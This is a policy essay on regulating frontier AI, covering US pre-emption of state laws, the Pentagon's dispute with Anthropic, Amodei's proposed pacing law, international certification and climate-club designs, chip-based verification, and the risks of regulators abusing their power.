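The US government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states could also lose some broadband funding if the administration considered their AI laws too burdensome.

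Overriding state AI laws now would mainly remove the only American statutes written for frontier models, because Congress has not passed a national standard. Supporters of overriding them argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. A single national standard would be simpler, and small companies would benefit most. But the president cannot repeal a state law by himself. New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after his order, so it has not stopped the states, although it may have made some legislators more cautious.

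Some of the pressure on the EU's AI Act came from member states. During the final negotiations in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models. France had a promising developer, Mistral, to protect. The Act kept the rules in a milder form.

The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used to choose employees or decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules were moved to August 2028. Some delay was justified because the technical standards that companies needed were late. More than 40 European business leaders had also asked for a two-year pause, and the American government had criticised the EU's digital rules.

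This postponement did little to help frontier developers. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The delay is better evidence that a deadline in EU law can be moved when enough governments and companies want it to be.

The United States has also resisted rules made abroad. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. The next month his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. China says it supports a leading role for the United Nations and has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.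 But it hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into its companies, so its support has required few concessions.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government can also use exclusion to weaken limits on AI. In early 2026, the US military fell out with Anthropic, which had been supplying it with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

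Congress created such designations to protect government systems from suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. A designated company can lose more than its own government contracts, because other contractors may also have to stop using its products in their military work.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the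 case, The Next Web reported, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government had a serious concern. A military can't safely rely on a supplier that might change or withdraw a product during an operation, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the armed forces fight. If the Pentagon had simply bought from a competitor, few people could have objected.

But the designation did much more than end a contract. The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier the Pentagon quarrels with, because every developer that updates its own models can influence them. In aviation, a company loses access to a market for falling below a safety standard, whereas this company lost access after asking for stricter limits than the law required. Other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing the government a dangerous use of their models is risky.

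### Three causes, and which are worse in AI

These failures happen partly because regulators depend on the companies they regulate. The FAA needed Boeing's engineers because it had too few of its own. AI regulators have an even worse shortage of experts and no agreed measure of safety. The American government also buys AI from the companies it would have to restrain. Its dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may, as a customer, want fewer safeguards than its supplier does.

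Rivalry between states can affect even a well-staffed regulator. Osborne defended HSBC partly because it was British, and the United States disabled the WTO's appeals stage because it disliked rulings that restrained its trade policy. The rivalry is much stronger in AI, because many officials in Washington and Beijing expect AI to decide which country is militarily stronger, which nobody expected of the 737 MAX. Countries also have a reason to cooperate on aviation, since an airliner is of limited use if foreign governments won't let it land, whereas a government can use a powerful AI model at home without foreign approval.

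Concentration in a few firms is not clearly a worse problem in AI than in aviation or banking. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, and an airline that drops one may wait years for aircraft from the other. A business can often switch to a different AI model within days or weeks, as Anthropic's customers could during the June shutdown. A regulator could therefore suspend one frontier model with less damage than officials feared closing HSBC would cause.

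This advantage may not last. If banks and hospitals build their systems around one model, suspending it will become much more disruptive. Regulation could also increase concentration because, as United Nations University points out, start-ups often can't afford the lawyers that large companies use to deal with dozens of different regimes.

Rivalry is the hardest of these causes to remove. Congress could give an American regulator more staff and money, but it cannot by itself stop China from developing AI faster.

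### Can rivals and courts restrain powerful companies?

Powerful actors also restrain each other, which is the best reason to think AI companies will not escape every rule. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's model that led to the June shutdown. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future, so the industry funds both sides of the argument, though not equally.

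Rival governments can also restrict a product that its home regulator allows. The FAA could not keep the 737 MAX flying worldwide once China and the EU had grounded it, and soon had to ground the plane itself. The EU could similarly restrict an American model that the US government still allowed, although this would protect Europeans less completely than grounding a plane does.

Courts have helped too, most clearly when the California court ruled against the Pentagon. But they are slow, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Anthropic waited months for its two rulings, which reached opposite results. Commerce lifted its June export order before any court decided whether the order was legal.

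Another argument is that a small number of companies is easier to watch. FINRA has to oversee thousands of brokerage firms, while an AI regulator could station inspectors at every leading developer. That would make breaches easier to catch, but it would have helped less with Boeing and HSBC, where officials knew enough to act but hesitated over the consequences. The FAA had an office devoted to Boeing and a forecast of 15 more crashes, and prosecutors had extensive evidence against HSBC.

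## What would have to change

The hardest part of making AI rules last is stopping rival companies and governments from defecting. Some proposals would do this by giving one government the power to stop a developer, while others rely on a group of governments to shut out countries that don't regulate their developers.

### Amodei's outline for a law

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei published an outline of legislation that would bind his own company and its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants development to be slow enough for companies to keep it safe.

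Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR.

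The plan would also limit how fast AI improves. A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not pass one until its safety and security measures had caught up. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the result as "something close to a license to train". Such a licence would cover models that a developer never releases, and none of the American state laws can block those models.

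The waiting period matters most if AI takes over most of the research. If each model helped build its successor and the work took almost no time, a 60-day wait would still limit a developer to about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. The law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. Otherwise a developer could make many small improvements, each too small to trigger a wait.

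The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. If only one company waited 90 days, its rivals would gain a 90-day lead. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He argues that a law is needed because "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

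Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a similar appeal on the same day, calling for shared limits on AI capability that developers could raise as they prove their safeguards work. Parekh points out that their plan includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement, so it would have the same weakness as the earlier promises.

Amodei's plan names an enforcer, but the enforcer would need reliable tests to set thresholds, and nobody has them yet. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that no one knows what "pacing" AI would involve, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one. Bank regulation started with crude rules too. The first Basel standard, in 1988, sorted a bank's assets into a few broad risk categories, and supervisors have since rewritten it twice. But banks exploited those categories for years, and an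 AI regulator might not have that long to correct its thresholds.

### Would the law protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that testing and audits have fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb and a start-up cannot. He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

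His point about fixed costs is sound. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. However, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups and custom models would be exempt. California already reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

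This answers most of the complaint, but it doesn't help a start-up that reaches the frontier before it has much revenue. Exempting the start-up would leave one of the most dangerous models untested, while making it pay for tests could bankrupt it. The regulator could avoid this choice by funding the tests through an industry-wide levy proportional to each company's revenue.

The exemption for small models also has critics. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. A law can't fully satisfy both these advocates and Sacks.

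In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not set its pace. Amodei would let a government agency set the thresholds, which partly answers the objection. But the agency would need experts, and most of them work for the developers.

### The Senate's draft bill

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with some of the same features. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

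The prospects for legislation were poor. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had little consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. By September 29, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. Trump and six executives signed their voluntary accord the same day.

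Overriding state laws would probably make such a bill easier for the industry and many Republicans to accept. But it could replace duties that state attorneys general can enforce now with a federal power that a president might never use. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would let Congress override states only on the specific points that federal law covers. That might be a workable compromise, since a developer would face one set of tests but could still face a state lawsuit.

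Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. President Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacts. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

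### Are model weights speech?

American courts could also block part of a licensing law. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission to publish, and a developer that releases an open-weight model could argue that it is publishing.

The best precedent for that argument is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that requiring an export licence for his source code violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

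Model weights are different because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Alan Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to communicate. The argument is persuasive, but researchers study weights to learn how models work, and no court has settled whether the First Amendment protects distributing them.

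Careful drafting could help a law on model weights survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly and had to justify any ban in court. A law on model weights could include the same protections and apply only to models that had failed a published test. The First Amendment objection is weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, since selling a service looks more like ordinary business. It is therefore most serious for open-weight models, which a regulator cannot recall after publication.

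### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national law can't bind a developer that neither operates nor sells in the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to make each government regulate its own developers.

Under jurisdictional certification, countries would first agree on minimum standards, and each would set up a regulator to apply them. The IAIO would then audit the regulators rather than the companies, and certify each country that met the standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. After a grace period, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into law to keep its certificate.

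That last requirement is the cleverest part of the plan. In most agreements, punishing a violator costs money, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Under the IAIO, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate with each other to avoid enforcing the rules.

The IAIO's structure comes mostly from ICAO, FATF and the UN's shipping agency. ICAO and FATF audit countries and leave others to shut out those that fail. But the FAA can keep accepting airlines from a badly run country without losing status at ICAO. In this respect the IAIO is closer to the ozone treaty, which required members to stop trading CFCs with outsiders.

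Auditing governments has a practical advantage in AI. The national regulator would inspect a developer's offices, so international inspectors, who could steal its secrets, would not have to enter them. Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, so they wouldn't need many experts of their own.

The import ban would be much harder to enforce than an airline ban. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. Members of the ozone treaty faced a similar problem with products that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that banning these was not feasible. Trager and colleagues describe how forestry certifiers follow timber from the forest to the shop, but a company can use an AI model without leaving any trace in its product. A narrower ban on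 AI services themselves would be more realistic, because a foreign provider needs customers, payments and usually local data centres.

The plan also leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues defend this on the grounds that private companies do most frontier development and arms control would take longer. But a government could move its riskiest training into a military programme and keep its certificate.

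The United States could stop the project. It has no federal regulator for frontier models, so it would fail an audit today, and its government rejects centralised international control of AI. China could also refuse to take part. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a smaller group of countries if necessary and adding others later.

### Why a club of states can hold together

The economist William Nordhaus explained in *Climate Clubs* (2015) how a small group can grow. Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each would like to leave the work to the rest. Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. In his model of 15 regions, no group that made deep cuts was stable without the tariff. With a tariff of a few percent, most regions joined when the carbon price was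 moderate, but few joined when it was $100 a ton.

A state joins a club like this when it would lose more by staying outside than by following the rules. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the loss from staying outside grows in proportion to the club's share of the world market for chips, models and AI services.

| Type of country | Yearly cost of the rules | Yearly loss if every other country shut it out | Joins when the club's market share exceeds |
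|---|---|---|---|
| Buys its chips and models abroad | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Has AI developers but imports chips | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% |
| Makes its own chips and models | $6 billion | $4 billion | Never |

Suppose the founders have 30 percent of the market. A country that buys everything abroad would lose $3 billion by staying out of the club and pay $1 billion to join, so it joins. If all such countries together have 35 percent, the club grows to 65 percent. A country with developers, which would not have joined the founders alone, would now lose $6.5 billion by staying out, so it joins too. If it has 10 percent, the club ends up with 75 percent.

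The country with its own chips and models has the remaining 25 percent. Staying out costs it 75 percent of $4 billion, or $3 billion, half the cost of the rules.

A supplier outside the club can also draw members out. Suppose it sells to anyone, and its products can replace 60 percent of what the club withholds. The country with developers would then lose only $2.6 billion by leaving, less than membership costs it, so it would leave. The countries that buy everything abroad would stay, because membership costs them only $1 billion. The club would therefore lose a member that matters much more than the remaining ones, which have the least to regulate.

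The members could pay the self-sufficient country to join, as the ozone treaty's fund did for developing countries. In this example, that would take $3 billion a year. The country would join without payment if its government wanted most of the rules anyway, perhaps because it feared losing control of its own models. The true cost of the rules to the country would then be much lower than $6 billion.

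Another weakness of an AI club is that its members lose income when they punish outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, so their chipmakers will lobby for exceptions. Members of Nordhaus's club may gain from punishing outsiders, because tariffs bring in revenue.

China is the obvious candidate for the third row, though it is not yet self-sufficient. It still wants foreign chips, and Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it. But threatening to withhold chips over safety would add little to the existing controls unless the United States also promised to sell China chips if it kept the rules. Amodei instead wants stricter export controls alongside domestic rules. This may preserve America's lead, but it gives up access to chips, the most valuable thing a club could offer.

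### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get many countries to agree first and leave penalties until later, if they come at all. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The compact's central principle would be that humans must always keep control of AI.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

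The second and third guardrails could become testable duties if the compact set a deadline for reports and gave inspectors a right of entry. As announced, it does neither, and it has no penalty or means of exclusion. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Both are in the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the text or weaken it until it required nothing new.

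Britain will also seek international agreement on AI rules before introducing a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids putting companies in Britain at a disadvantage. But Britain would be more persuasive if its own institute could already demand access to models, and it would have something to offer other countries in return for doing the same.

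A G20 statement can still have an effect if someone is ready to publish a list of the countries that fall short. In April 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions, and the OECD published such a list the same day. Tax havens signed more than 300 agreements to share bank information that year. But Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) that tax evasion changed much less, because some depositors moved their money to havens that had no agreement with their home country.

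### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement between rivals also needs a way to detect cheating. Software is easy to hide, but a large training run needs a building, thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind developers used in 2024 draws roughly 150 megawatts, so satellites can often spot its cooling equipment and power lines.

Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, which the chip's owner could not alter. The developer would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would take the snapshots from a random sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check that the records were accurate.

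Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 200 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 2,000 is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 percent.

The calculation covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest exploring a register that gives each specialised AI chip an identification number and records its owner. Starting with new chips would be easiest because so few factories make them. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Nvidia's trouble finding about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed shows how quickly a paper record can become inaccurate.

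Chips could also help verify their own location. A server at a known location sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. According to Mowshowitz, it is one of three export-control bills that Amodei supports.

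That bill is meant to catch smugglers, but China sees such features as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China would be more likely to accept a system that both countries designed and that also covered American data centres. Rivals have accepted similar intrusions before. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, although inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia later suspended its participation.

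Missiles are easier to count than AI models, because models can be copied. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs for a given capability, so any limit on computing power would need regular revision. Checking chips could probably reveal a very large secret training run, but it would not reveal a stolen model running on a few machines.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on such tools. That work would be useful even without a treaty, because governments can't negotiate over inspections that nobody knows how to carry out.

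### Did aviation and finance need disasters?

Governments often created their strongest regulators after a catastrophe. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and military jets hit two more airliners in the spring of 1958. Congress created the FAA that August. It had created federal deposit insurance after about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, months after the German bank Herstatt collapsed without paying its debts to foreign banks. The EU created its list of banned airlines after a 2004 crash in Egypt killed 148 people, most of them French.

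There are exceptions. The aviation industry asked for the 1926 law under which the United States began licensing pilots and aircraft, because it thought passengers would not fly without federal safety rules. Governments negotiated the Chicago Convention during the Second World War to prepare for the air travel they expected afterwards. FATF began as a response to the drug trade, not to a single scandal.

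In aviation, companies and governments accepted common rules early when they needed them to do business, but they were slower to give regulators power over unwilling companies. AI companies need common rules less, because a model can work in any country without international permission. This makes it more likely that regulators will get strong powers only after a disaster. The incidents of 2026 alarmed many people, but they injured nobody and have not yet led to a federal statute.

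Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan. An aircraft accident kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage to study, while an AI catastrophe could be far larger and perhaps irreversible. Politicians may also have less time to act. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from almost useless at programming to doing most of it at the leading AI companies in only four years.

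Preparation helps when a law becomes politically possible. In 1957 Edward Curtis, a presidential adviser, recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress therefore had a plan to work from the following year, when it passed a law creating one three months after a senator introduced the bill. Reformers could similarly write an AI bill, test its definitions and train inspectors before they have the votes to pass it.

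### What could happen first

Some improvements need no new law. The EU can use its powers to evaluate models and impose fines. California can choose how strictly to apply SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The federal government could publish the framework it uses to review models and refuse to buy from developers that have not had an independent audit. The Commerce Department could say in advance what would lead it to restrict a model. It could also add safety conditions to some chip licences, since it already requires laboratory tests for chips that go to China. None of these steps would compel a developer to accept inspectors in the United States.

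That would require an act of Congress, as would any power to stop training, any levy on developers or any cap on a company's growth. State legislatures could do some of this for companies that operate in their states, but they can't share classified intelligence or negotiate with China. Since President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, the next two years are more likely to produce state laws and a narrow federal compromise than Amodei's full plan.

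A common argument against the United States acting alone is that China would overtake it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that American rules would slow China too. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. This is true to some extent, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying. The reply is convincing for a delay of a few months, but much less so for one of several years.

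Longer delays would therefore need an agreement between the two countries, as would inspections in both countries' data centres and any club strong enough to bring in China. They have made a small start with a hotline for reporting incidents, which the White House announced in September and Amodei welcomed. The hotline requires neither side to give up anything it values, but each could learn whether the other reports honestly before either depends on such reports for something larger.

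### When the enforcer abuses its power

An agency that could stop a company from training its next model could also ruin the company. Officials might use that power to punish a critic, help a friendly competitor or demand changes to what a model says about politics. Strong financial regulators have been accused of similar abuses. In 2018 New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the group could sue, because its allegations, if true, amounted to unconstitutional coercion. FATF has acknowledged that some governments harmed legitimate charities by misapplying its standards.

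The danger would be greater in AI, because governments want to use the technology themselves. The Pentagon has already tried to exclude Anthropic after a dispute about military use. Trager and colleagues warn that governments may also try to use an international body's inspectors to obtain foreign developers' technology.

Amodei's answer, quoted by Stanton, is a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The law could require the published standards, written reasons and fast appeals that the June order against Anthropic lacked. It could also separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether to block it, so that an official who wanted to punish a company would need a test result to justify blocking its model. These protections could delay a justified order, but the law could avoid most of the delay by copying the FAA's emergency procedure,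 in which the order takes effect before the appeal.

These dangers are not a good reason to leave the law as it is, because the June order rested on powers that Congress had not designed for AI. A new statute would make abuse harder only if it replaced those powers as they apply to AI models. If it left them in place, an official who could not justify an order under the new statute could issue it under the old powers.
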